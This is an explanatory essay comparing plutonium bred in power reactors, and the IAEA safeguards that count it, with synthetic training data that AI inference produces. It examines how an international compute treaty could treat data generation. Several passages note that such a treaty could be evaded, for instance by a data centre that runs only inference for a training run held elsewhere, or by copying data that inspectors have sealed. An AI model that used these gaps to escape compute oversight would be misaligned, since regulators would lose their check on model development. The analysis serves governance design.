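# Plutonium from civilian power reactors as a comparison for training data made by AI inference

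## Background: reactors, AI models and the line between use and production

A nuclear power reactor fuelled with uranium makes plutonium as a by-product of generating electricity. Anyone who separates the plutonium from the spent fuel (the irradiated fuel that operators take out of the reactor) has a material that can be used in a bomb. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. People run AI models to get answers, translations or working code, and developers can use those outputs as data to train the next model. In both fields, an activity that almost everyone wants to permit produces the input to an activity that some want to restrict. Governments have had a treaty for the nuclear case since 1968, but the matter is still open for AI.

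### Power reactors and plutonium

A power reactor uses a controlled chain reaction to supply electricity or heat. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing heat and more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. In the usual layout, as described by Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, the uranium sits in long sealed tubes called fuel rods. Each fuel assembly contains 100 to 200 rods, and a reactor core holds hundreds of assemblies. Water flowing past the rods carries off the heat and becomes steam, which turns a turbine connected to a generator.

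Demand for nuclear power is strong. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*, 2026), and 38 countries have endorsed the goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Few countries would accept a rule against plutonium that also ruled out uranium-fuelled reactors.

Running a power reactor also produces plutonium, element 94. The element occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238, the isotope (variety of the element) that makes up over 99% of natural uranium, captures a neutron and then decays. A typical large reactor of 1,000 megawatts discharges about 25 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing up to 290 kg of plutonium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Plutonium*, a reference page from the industry's trade body. Reactors worldwide discharge about 70 tonnes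 of plutonium a year.

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, meaning isotopes of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki in 1945. Plutonium for weapons normally comes from reprocessing, the chemical treatment that separates it from irradiated uranium (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in *Special Nuclear Material* that concentrated plutonium-239 could be a primary ingredient of a nuclear explosive.

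The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that a state might make one explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. One large reactor discharges up to 36 significant quantities a year, and the world's reactors together discharge more than 8,000.

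The danger is smaller than those numbers suggest, because the plutonium leaves the reactor mixed with uranium and with fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. The IAEA estimates that a state with all its facilities ready would need one to three months to turn plutonium in irradiated fuel into metal bomb components, compared with one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds. States and inspectors therefore place their tightest controls on separating the plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel.

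Fuel that stays in a power reactor for years builds up plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons and makes a bomb harder to design. The World Nuclear Association calls this "reactor-grade" plutonium entirely unsuitable for a bomb, but concedes on the same page that it can certainly be made to explode. The concession matters more, particularly because it comes from a trade body. The IAEA classes all plutonium, including reactor-grade, as "direct-use" material, meaning that it can be used in explosives without further enrichment or transmutation, unless 80% or more of it is plutonium-238.

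### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members into two groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all others promise in Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to share equipment and know-how. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

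Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty links the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons to the right to peaceful nuclear energy by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They apply to this material "whether it is being produced, processed or used", and they must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

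The treaty permits "research, production and use of nuclear energy" in a single phrase, so it distinguishes peaceful from explosive purposes rather than production from use. A country may make 290 kg of plutonium a year in a reactor, but it may not divert the plutonium to a weapon, and it must let inspectors count the material so that others can tell if it does.

This bargain is under strain. In May 2026 a third review conference in a row ended without an agreed outcome, as the Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence about Iran. Western states wanted the conference to express concern over Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement, while Iran objected that the United States and Israel had attacked safeguarded nuclear facilities. Delegates still declared their support for the treaty's main elements, including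 peaceful use under safeguards. The conference failed over who had broken the rules and what others may do about it, not over the permission to run reactors.

### Parameters, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training is computation that changes the parameters. In pre-training, the developer starts with more or less random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text. Post-training adjusts them further, for instance by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

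Inference means running the model with its parameters fixed, for example to answer a user's question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as generating outputs from an input by applying what the model learnt in training.

Synthetic data is data that an AI model has produced and that a developer uses, or could use, to train a model. Some developers generate it on purpose. It also accumulates as a by-product of serving customers, whose conversations with the model, along with their corrections and ratings, could later be used for training. This by-product data is the closer match to plutonium in a power reactor. The match is imperfect because a reactor operator cannot avoid making plutonium, whereas an AI company can delete its logs or leave them unused.

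Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, performs at most about $10^{15}$ (a million billion) per second. At that rate, a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or 10,000 of them a little over a day.

The research organisation Forethought gives a rough formula for a model's lifetime computation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

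$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the pre-training data, $d$ the number of answers the model generates and $I$ the number of tokens per answer. The formula leaves out small constant factors. For a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Forethought uses the round numbers $N = 10^{12}$, $D = 10^{13}$ and $I = 10^3$. Pre-training then takes about $10^{25}$ FLOP and a single answer about $10^{15}$. After ten billion answers, inference has used as much computation as pre-training did, and Forethought reports that commercial frontier models usually pass that point. A model that generates as many tokens as its training data contained therefore uses roughly as much computation for inference as for pre-training.

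A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which training a model triggers duties or a ban. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses $10^{25}$ FLOP. Lawmakers like such thresholds because they cover only the few models that might be dangerous. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

### Why proposals permit inference and restrict training

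*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of an international limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that sees AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$, and let people keep using existing models. They modelled its preamble on the NPT's, including the idea that members should share the benefits of whatever is safe to permit. They accept that no government is ready to sign it.

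Part of the reason for allowing inference is that people value the work existing models do. A treaty that shut those models down would sacrifice far more, and fewer countries would sign it. Scher and colleagues are also worried about models that nobody has trained yet. If existing models are tolerable but future ones may not be, a treaty needs to prevent the production of new models rather than the use of current ones.

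Training is also easier to inspect than inference. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and benefits greatly from having them in one data centre, whereas a company can spread inference over many locations, as Forethought points out. The total compute used to train a model is fixed once training ends, but the amount of inference behind its answers varies by user and question, so a limit on inference would have to regulate what people do with a model as well as the model itself. Scher and colleagues expect that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governance might reach inference, found no duty on inference in the EU and US threshold rules it compared.

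Scher and colleagues think a treaty would have to control inference as well once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could automate much of AI development. Their exemption for inference therefore depends on a judgement about how capable existing models are, which can go out of date.

### Where synthetic data fits

Inspectors under such a treaty would first distinguish chips that run existing models from chips that train new ones. Synthetic data makes this distinction less informative, because a data centre can pass the check by running only inference for months, even if all its output is meant for a training run elsewhere.

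Inference can also produce good training data. A model often answers a question better when it uses more computation, and Forethought's rule of thumb from early 2025 equates a tenfold increase in inference with roughly a fivefold increase in pre-training. A developer can have a model use this extra computation to attempt many mathematical proofs or computer programs, keep the ones that pass checks, and train a new model on them. The better data makes the new model more capable for the same number of training FLOP, so a fixed FLOP threshold exempts stronger models than its drafters intended.

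That does not settle how a treaty should treat the inference. Synthetic data doesn't change any model's parameters until someone trains on it, and that training run still counts towards the threshold. Forethought itself thinks the main direct effect of using such data for pre-training is to let developers resume scaling up their training runs, and thresholds measure the size of those runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues shows that the inference is awkward to classify. Its definition of a training run covers only computation that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes generating data, but a separate definition lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models.

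Three answers are available:

- Generating training data is use. Anyone who may run a model may run it for this purpose as well, and only the later training run counts against the limit.
- Generating training data is production. It belongs to the making of the next model, so the computation spent on it counts towards the limit on training, or falls under a limit of its own.
- A treaty counts the data when a model makes it and controls it when a developer uses it for training. Developers may generate the data but must declare it, and permission becomes necessary at the point where the data enters a training run.

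A hypothetical case shows how much these answers differ. Suppose the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues are in force, and a developer has an existing model of $10^{12}$ parameters write $10^{13}$ tokens. By Forethought's formula, that takes about $10^{25}$ FLOP of inference. The developer keeps the best tenth of the text and trains a new model of $10^{11}$ parameters on it, using about $10^{23}$ FLOP. If generating the data counts as use, only the $10^{23}$ FLOP of training counts toward the limits, and the project may go ahead with the authorities' approval and monitoring. If it counts as production, the total is just over $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the level at which the ban begins. Under the remaining answer, the developer enters the $10^{25}$ FLOP and the resulting text in a register. When the developer asks to train on the text, the authorities decide whether to allow it, knowing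 where the text came from and how much compute it took to make.

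## How a power reactor makes plutonium

A uranium-fuelled power reactor inevitably makes plutonium because most of its fuel is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from under 1% to at most about 5% in ordinary power-reactor fuel, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Some of the uranium-238 nuclei absorb neutrons from the chain reaction and become plutonium. The operator controls how long the fuel stays in the reactor, which determines the mix of plutonium isotopes and how desirable the plutonium would be for a weapons programme.

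### The chain from uranium to plutonium

A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron becomes uranium-239, which is unstable. It goes through beta decay, in which one of the neutrons in the nucleus turns into a proton and an electron flies out. The nucleus now has 93 protons instead of 92, which makes it neptunium-239. A second beta decay adds another proton and produces plutonium-239. The reference page *What is Plutonium* gives the half-lives, meaning the time in which half of a sample decays:

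$$^{238}\mathrm{U} + n \;\rightarrow\; {}^{239}\mathrm{U} \;\xrightarrow{\;23.5\ \text{minutes}\;}\; {}^{239}\mathrm{Np} \;\xrightarrow{\;2.36\ \text{days}\;}\; {}^{239}\mathrm{Pu}$$

Within three weeks, more than 99% of the neptunium has become plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so almost none of it decays while it is in the reactor, where it can absorb another neutron.

When a plutonium-239 nucleus absorbs a neutron, about two times in three it splits and releases heat, as uranium-235 does. Physicists call uranium-238 "fertile" because it doesn't split readily but turns into plutonium-239, which does. IN2P3's *Transforming a fertile nucleus into a fissile nucleus*, a page from France's institute for nuclear and particle physics, describes this as splitting "with a delay or by proxy". When plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting, it becomes plutonium-240.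 Another capture makes plutonium-241, and one more makes plutonium-242. The slow neutrons in an ordinary reactor split plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 easily, so the reactor burns both as it makes them. They rarely split plutonium-240, so it builds up.

Light-water reactors, the most common kind, use ordinary water to cool their fuel. When the fuel leaves the reactor, its plutonium is about 53% plutonium-239, 25% plutonium-240, 15% plutonium-241 and 5% plutonium-242, according to the World Nuclear Association. The remaining 2% is plutonium-238, which gives off most of the plutonium's heat.

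The plutonium that splits in place supplies about a third of the heat in a light-water reactor and about 60% in a heavy-water reactor, whose water contains a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs fewer neutrons. The plutonium left in the spent fuel is the part that did not split.

### One reactor's yearly output

A reactor with an electrical output of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) produces about three gigawatts of heat, because it converts only about a third of the heat into electricity. Engineers measure the energy they have taken out of fuel as burnup, in gigawatt-days of heat per tonne of uranium (GWd/t). A typical figure for American reactors is 45 GWd/t. If the reactor runs for 90% of the year, the fuel it uses up is

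$$\frac{3\ \text{GW} \times 365\ \text{days} \times 0.9}{45\ \text{GWd/t}} \approx 22\ \text{tonnes}$$

Official US statistics in *Nuclear & Uranium* give a similar result. US reactors discharged 2,445 tonnes of fuel in 2012, at an average burnup of about 45 GWd/t. The fleet had a capacity of roughly 100 gigawatts, so it discharged about 24 tonnes per gigawatt.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that American spent fuel is about 1% plutonium by weight. Twenty to 25 tonnes of fuel therefore contain 200 to 250 kg of plutonium, or 25 to 31 significant quantities a year at the 8 kg each that IAEA inspectors use for planning. The World Nuclear Association's figure of 290 kg is what 25 tonnes would contain at 1.15% plutonium, the share the association gives for fuel with a burnup of 42 GWd/t. The two estimates differ only in rounding and in the fuel they assume.

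By the same numbers, the reactor burns nearly 60% of the plutonium it makes. Plutonium supplies a third of the year's heat, or about 330 gigawatt-days. Splitting a kilogram of it releases about 0.95 gigawatt-days, so the reactor must split about 350 kg a year. Adding the 250 kg left in the spent fuel gives a total of roughly 600 kg made. This fits the association's statement that well over half of the plutonium burns in the reactor. A limit on the amount of plutonium made would therefore cover more than twice as much material as anyone could separate from the spent fuel.

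### Burnup and grade

Making plutonium-239 takes one neutron capture, and making plutonium-240 takes two. Early in the life of the fuel, the amount of plutonium-239 grows roughly in proportion to the number of neutrons that have passed through, and the amount of plutonium-240 grows with the square of that number. Plutonium-240's share of the total therefore starts near zero and rises roughly in proportion to burnup. In Britain's first generation of gas-cooled power reactors, the Magnox type, plutonium-240 makes up about 7% of the plutonium at 1 GWd/t, 17% at 3 GWd/t and 25% at 5 GWd/t.

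Plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons and heat, so weapons programmes keep it to a minimum by taking the fuel out early. The US National Academies say that plutonium removed from the reactor at short intervals "consists almost entirely of Pu-239". Fuel usually spends two to three months in a military production reactor, compared with about three years in a power reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association.

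The operator determines the plutonium's grade while the fuel is still in the reactor. Reprocessing can't improve the grade afterwards, because the isotopes of plutonium have practically the same chemistry.

The US Department of Energy, which makes American nuclear weapons, grades plutonium by its share of plutonium-240. *Plutonium Isotopics*, a 1997 conference paper from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, gives the definitions. Weapon-grade plutonium contains no more than 7% plutonium-240, fuel-grade between 7% and 19%, and reactor-grade 19% or more. Until the early 1970s there was no fuel-grade category, and American officials called everything above 7% "reactor-grade". The change still causes confusion about a 1962 American nuclear test.

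### What the refuelling schedule gives away

The plutonium's grade depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor, so an outsider can learn something about an operator's purpose from the refuelling schedule. How much they can learn depends on the type of reactor. The burnup and plutonium-240 figures below come from the Australian paper.

| Reactor type | Refuelling | Normal burnup (GWd/t) | Burnup at which plutonium-240 reaches 7% (GWd/t) | Plutonium-240 in normal spent fuel |
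|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water (pressurised) | Shut down | 33.0 | 4.8 | 24.1% |
| Heavy-water | While running | 7.5 | 1.6 | 26.9% |
| Gas-cooled (Magnox type) | Often while running | 3.6 | 1.0 | 18.1% |

Production of weapon-grade plutonium is easiest to detect in light-water reactors, because the operator has to shut the reactor down to reach the fuel. *Integrated Waste Management System and Tools for SNF Management* (Gadey, Joseph and Petersen, 2025) reports that American operators do so every 18 to 24 months, replacing part of the fuel each time. Burnups have risen since the Australian paper, so an operator who wanted weapon-grade plutonium would now have to remove fuel after about a tenth of its normal use. That would take a gigawatt off the grid months ahead of schedule and waste most of the energy in expensive fuel, so neighbours, inspectors and the electricity company's accountants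 would notice.

Early fuel removal is much harder to detect at a heavy-water reactor, because the operator replaces fuel a few bundles at a time while the reactor is running, without a shutdown that inspectors could notice. Operators also remove defective fuel the same way as fuel at the end of its normal life. A bundle removed early for weapon-grade plutonium therefore looks much like one removed early because of a defect, and inspectors have to track the fuel itself. Many gas-cooled reactors also refuel while running, and their normal burnup is less than four times the weapon-grade level, so producing weapon-grade plutonium requires a smaller change from routine operation.

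Early discharge of fuel is evidence that a reactor is being used to make plutonium for weapons, but it isn't proof. In the early 1970s, leaking fuel rods forced the owner of Dresden-2, an American light-water reactor, to remove the entire first load of fuel. It contained a few hundred kilograms of plutonium, enough for dozens of bombs, and 89% to 95% of it was plutonium-239, which is at or near weapon grade. First loads of fuel generally come out at a burnup of around 14 GWd/t, well below the normal figure.

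The schedule is not a useful guide for fast breeder reactors, another type of civilian reactor. These reactors use fast neutrons to make more fuel than they burn, and the new fuel forms in a "blanket" of uranium around the core. In normal operation, the plutonium in the blanket contains only about 4% plutonium-240, which makes it weapon-grade.

Still, the record suggests that the economics of power reactors discourage military use. The World Nuclear Association, a trade body with an interest in the claim, says nobody has ever made weapons material in the light-water and heavy-water designs that account for 96% of the world's nuclear capacity. *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* (Pochon, 2026) similarly reports that countries that reprocessed fuel for weapons mostly took lightly irradiated fuel from reactors dedicated to that purpose. An AI data centre has no obvious equivalent of burnup, since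 a model does the same computation whether a customer reads the answer or a developer stores it for training.

### Calder Hall

The first nuclear power station to operate on a commercial scale produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons. Britain decided in 1947 to build atomic weapons and chose a plutonium bomb because it could not yet enrich uranium (Taylor, 2016, *August 27, 1956*). Its first two production reactors, at Windscale on the coast of Cumbria, made no electricity. They also could not make enough plutonium for the 200 bombs the government had in mind, according to *England's Atomic Age* (Cocroft, 2006), a survey for English Heritage. In August 1953 work began next door on the station's reactors, which were codenamed PIPPA, for "pressurised pile producing power and plutonium".

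Calder Hall openly put plutonium before electricity. In November 1955 the trade magazine *The Engineer* described electricity there "as a by-product in the production of plutonium", in a passage reprinted in Ford's *November 1955*. *Letter sent to the Daily Mail* (Lowry, 2016) notes that an official book of October 1956 called the station a "dual-purpose plant" and conceded that the civil programme partly depended on the military one. Queen Elizabeth II opened the station that same month. By 1960 the site had four reactors of about 50 megawatts each, and a sister station at Chapelcross in Scotland had four more.

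The fuel schedule matched the priorities. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom* reports two fuel changes a year and a burnup of 0.4 to 0.6 GWd/t, about half the level at which plutonium from this type of reactor stops being weapon-grade. The operators worked this way until 1964. After that, Cocroft writes, they ran both stations on a civil fuel cycle that does not yield weapon-grade plutonium, "with perhaps an exception" in the late 1970s. Calder Hall generated electricity until 2003. The buildings and the type of fuel stayed the same after 1964, so a rule that classified reactors as civilian or military by their design would have misclassified Calder Hall for part of its life.

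The double role also made the plutonium hard to trace. Calder Hall's fuel went through the same reprocessing plant as fuel from the civil programme. In 2000 the Ministry of Defence tried to reconstruct the history of Britain's military plutonium in *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*. According to the surviving records, the weapons stock should have been 3.2 tonnes, but the ministry had 3.5 tonnes. It blamed poor record-keeping in the 1950s and early 1960s for the surplus of 0.3 tonnes, which is more than 35 significant quantities. Britain also sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979, from both its civil and defence programmes. The ministry thought it very unlikely that American weapons contained British civil plutonium from before 1964, but it had no records that could settle the matter.

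Two reactors at Seversk, a closed city in Siberia, originally ran to make plutonium for Soviet weapons and later stayed open to supply heat and electricity. Between 1994 and their closure in 2008, they made about ten tonnes of plutonium as a by-product, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008).

### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

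Experts have argued for decades about whether plutonium from normal spent fuel is usable in weapons. If it were not, inspectors could largely ignore it and watch only for fuel discharged early.

The US government's main evidence is a nuclear test in Nevada in 1962. The government revealed in 1977 that the device had contained reactor-grade plutonium, and released a few more facts in 1994 in the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons. The plutonium came from Britain. The department would not disclose its isotopic composition, saying that this might help other countries build weapons.

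Without the plutonium's composition, the test proves less than it seems to. In 1962 "reactor-grade" still had its older, wider meaning. The Australian office mentions suggestions that the material was what is now called fuel-grade, probably near the weapon-grade end. The World Nuclear Association also thinks it did not meet the modern definition of reactor-grade. Statewatch's *BNF plutonium used in US tests* reports that British Nuclear Fuels, the state company that by then ran Calder Hall and Chapelcross, confirmed those two stations as the source. But plutonium from fuel on their usual military schedule would have been too pure to count as reactor-grade even by the 1962 definition. If both the company and the Department of Energy are right, the plutonium came from fuel that had stayed in the reactors longer than usual, and nothing public shows how much longer.

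The American defence analyst Gregory Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium…*, notes the irony that the 1962 test should have settled the argument over reactor-grade plutonium but has caused much of it. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the test material was reactor-grade in the modern sense and that such plutonium can make reliable weapons, although he is sometimes taken for a sceptic. He adds that Sweden and Pakistan both planned at some point to use it, and he wants a worldwide ban on reprocessing.

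The Department of Energy's general position, which does not depend on the 1962 test alone, is that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a nuclear weapon, though not all are "equally convenient or efficient". This statement comes from its arms control office's 1997 assessment of what to do with surplus Cold War plutonium, in a passage that circulates separately as *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). The department had explained in 1994 that the United States doesn't use reactor-grade plutonium in its own weapons because it is much more radioactive than weapons-grade plutonium, which complicates manufacture and storage and would expose workers and soldiers to radiation. American law also bars the use of plutonium from commercial reactors for defence.

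Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* (2002) that plutonium from light-water reactors "does not lend itself easily" to explosive devices, and that after one round of recycling as reactor fuel it practically does not lend itself to them at all. He proposes sorting plutonium into three categories so that inspectors can concentrate on the dangerous ones. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi goes further, calling the worry about reactor-grade plutonium unjustified. He blames much of it on the secrecy around the 1962 test and accuses the Department of Energy of being evasive.

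The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. The sceptics' phrase "does not lend itself easily" means that reactor-grade plutonium is difficult to use, and the Department of Energy agrees that it is the less convenient material. They disagree about how much protection that inconvenience provides. Every nuclear-armed state has built special reactors, which indicates that a government with a choice would prefer weapon-grade plutonium. But a desperate government that had only spent fuel from power stations might use the worse material. Safeguards have to allow for that possibility, and the sceptics' argument is weakest there. Their complaint about secrecy is a fair objection to using the 1962 test as evidence, but it doesn't show that the material is safe to ignore.

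The IAEA has sided with caution. Olli Heinonen, another former head of its safeguards department, writes in the foreword to Jones's book that advocates of a split between weapon-grade and reactor-grade plutonium have asked the agency to stop spending effort on the latter. After consulting the nuclear-weapon states, the agency's secretariat declined. (Synthetic data varies in quality too, so anyone drafting rules for it would have to decide whether to exempt the poorer grades.)

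However, a rule that covers all plutonium need not treat all of it alike. The Australian office accepts that reactor-grade plutonium could make an explosive, but argues that the dispute over it has distracted attention from low-burnup plutonium, which a diverter would want most. It would keep every grade under safeguards and inspect the low-burnup material more strictly. By its figures, this would take little extra effort, because the light-water spent fuel under safeguards in October 1996 contained about 157 tonnes of plutonium, of which only 0.8 tonnes was in fuel with a burnup below 10 GWd/t. That is about half of one per cent of the total, but still amounts to 100 significant quantities.

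## How spent fuel is counted and watched

While spent fuel is at a power station, IAEA inspectors count the fuel assemblies rather than weigh the plutonium in them. They rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved or opened the assemblies between visits. This works well while the assemblies stay whole, because a thief would have to remove a metal object about four metres long that gives off dangerous levels of radiation.

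The rules come from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for the safeguards agreements that the NPT requires. An agreement based on this model gives the agency both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards (IAEA, *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols*, 2016).

### One assembly, from delivery to storage

Safeguards begin before any fuel arrives, when the state gives the IAEA a description of the plant's layout, the nuclear material that will pass through it and the operator's accounting procedures. The IAEA uses this description to decide what to measure and where to put its equipment. Inspectors then check that the plant matches the description, and they keep the right to check again until the operator has decommissioned the plant.

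Under the original rule, a state could normally submit the design as late as 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The current rule requires preliminary information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the current rule in 2021, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that the agency has received no early design information for the new reactors Iran has announced.

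Suppose a light-water reactor receives a fresh assembly containing 500 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%. The operator records its serial number, weight and enrichment, and the state reports the delivery to the IAEA. Inspectors can read the serial number on the assembly and check the enrichment by measuring the uranium's gamma rays. The assembly is a minor worry at this stage because a diverter would need more than three like it and a way to enrich the uranium further. It contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, and a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235.

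During refuelling, the operator lowers the assembly into the core. Inspectors can count and identify the fuel while the reactor is open. After the operator closes the reactor, inspectors can seal the cover or point a camera at it, so that removing fuel early would leave evidence. Heavy-water reactors refuel while running, so the IAEA instead relies on radiation detectors that count the fuel bundles as they come out.

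After about three years the operator moves the assembly underwater to a storage pond. It now contains about 5 kg of plutonium, so two assemblies hold more than the 8 kg significant quantity. The assembly may stay in the pond for decades, move to a dry storage cask or leave for another site. The state must report each change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The operator periodically lists every item and its location, and inspectors compare the list with what is in the pond. If the assembly leaves the site, inspectors can seal its transport cask and check the seal when it arrives.

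### How the plutonium gets into the books

Safeguards staff call this method item accounting. They count intact, numbered assemblies and assume that, while an assembly stays intact, its contents change only by radioactive decay. Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid can't count items this way, and their books never balance exactly.

The operator still has to calculate the amount of plutonium in each assembly for the accounting records. A computer program starts with the composition of the fresh fuel and uses the reactor's power and the assembly's position over the years to work out which nuclei have split and which have absorbed neutrons.

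A rough version of the calculation fits on one line. At a burnup of 45 GWd/t, the assembly has released

$$0.5\ \text{t} \times 45\ \text{GWd/t} = 22.5\ \text{GWd}$$

of heat. Splitting a kilogram of heavy nuclei releases about 0.95 GWd, so about 24 kg has split. Another 5 kg, or 1% of the original uranium, is now plutonium. The operator therefore takes about 29 kg of uranium off the books and adds 5 kg of plutonium, under the heading "nuclear production".

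A calculation like this is usually off by a few per cent. A large reactor discharges up to about 250 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of just over 3% equals one significant quantity. An error that size would be alarming at a plant that handles loose plutonium, but it matters much less at a reactor, where nobody can remove the plutonium without removing fuel. Nobody measures the plutonium directly unless a reprocessing plant dissolves the assembly.

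Item accounting also depends on nobody being able to copy a fuel assembly. An inspector could number and seal a file of synthetic data, but counting the sealed files would not detect a copy the developer had already made.

### Seals, cameras and radiation

A seal provides evidence that someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. Each seal is uniquely identifiable and hard to open and close again without leaving traces. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) lists a lost or damaged seal as a possible "anomaly", a sign that might point to diversion or keep inspectors from ruling it out. A careless worker can also break a seal, but inspectors have to recheck the contents whatever the cause.

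Cameras cover the places where fuel has to pass, such as spent fuel storage areas, an example given by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. The images show whether a crane has moved or a cask has left, but not what is inside the cask. A power cut or a failed light leaves a gap in the record. At the end of 2024 the IAEA was receiving data remotely from 167 facilities in 32 countries, which lets it notice some failures before the next inspection.

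Inspectors use the fuel's radiation to check that an assembly is genuine in the first place, which seals and cameras cannot show. In a pond, the radiation knocks electrons loose, and some of them travel faster than light does in water, producing a faint blue and ultraviolet glow called Cherenkov light. An inspector stands on a bridge over the pond and looks straight down at each assembly through a viewer that amplifies the ultraviolet. Spent fuel shines brightly in the gaps between its rods, while a steel dummy shows only some light from its neighbours. The IAEA approved a robotic version of the viewer for routine inspections in 2024.

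Cherenkov viewing is quick and doesn't require moving the fuel. But the glow comes almost entirely from fission products and fades as they decay, so old or lightly used fuel can be too dim to judge. Cloudy water causes the same problem. An inspector may notice that many rods are missing from an assembly, but probably wouldn't notice if only a few were.

Detectors placed next to an assembly give more detail. Gamma rays from caesium-137, a fission product with a half-life of 30 years, rise roughly in proportion to burnup. Most of the neutrons come from curium-244, which builds up later in the fuel's life. Inspectors compare both readings with the burnup and cooling time the operator declared. If the readings fit, the calculated plutonium figure is probably about right. The detectors don't measure the plutonium itself, whose gamma rays are far weaker than those of the fission products.

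Inspectors rarely test every assembly. Suppose a pond holds $N$ assemblies, someone has replaced $d$ of them with dummies, and inspectors test $n$ at random. The chance that they miss all the dummies is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{d}$$

The IAEA plans its samples for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detection. If each assembly holds 5 kg of plutonium, a diverter needs two for a significant quantity, so $d = 2$. In a pond of 500 assemblies, inspectors would have to test 342 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two dummies, and 53 for a 20% chance.

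Seals and cameras make the lower figure easier to accept, because they preserve what inspectors learnt on earlier visits. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge", which Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* describes as a chain of verification over time. If that continuity is lost at a pond, inspectors can test the fuel again. A closed dry cask is much harder to recheck, so the IAEA often puts two independent monitoring systems on it. The agency recently approved such an arrangement for a dry store in Brazil, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

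### When safeguards end

INFCIRC/153 ends safeguards on nuclear material that has been consumed, is too diluted to use in any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The 24 kg of the example assembly that split in the reactor counts as consumed. The remaining uranium and the 5 kg of plutonium stay under safeguards.

Spent fuel stays under safeguards after it is buried. Under IAEA policy, fuel in a geological repository does not count as practicably irrecoverable, because a state could dig it up. Recovering the plutonium also gets easier with time, since most of the fission products' radiation dies away within a few centuries while almost all the plutonium-239 remains. The IAEA is therefore working out how to apply safeguards to repositories and to the plants that will package fuel for them.

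A state's responsibility also ends when it exports the fuel and the receiving state takes over. Separate provisions cover material that goes into non-nuclear products such as alloys, and material in military but non-explosive use, such as submarine fuel. IAEA inspectors have never had to apply the military-use provision to a submarine, but Australia and Brazil have told the agency of plans for nuclear-powered vessels.

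Synthetic data would fit badly into these rules because fission destroys plutonium, whereas a developer who trains a model on a text still has the text and can reuse it.

### How quickly inspectors should notice

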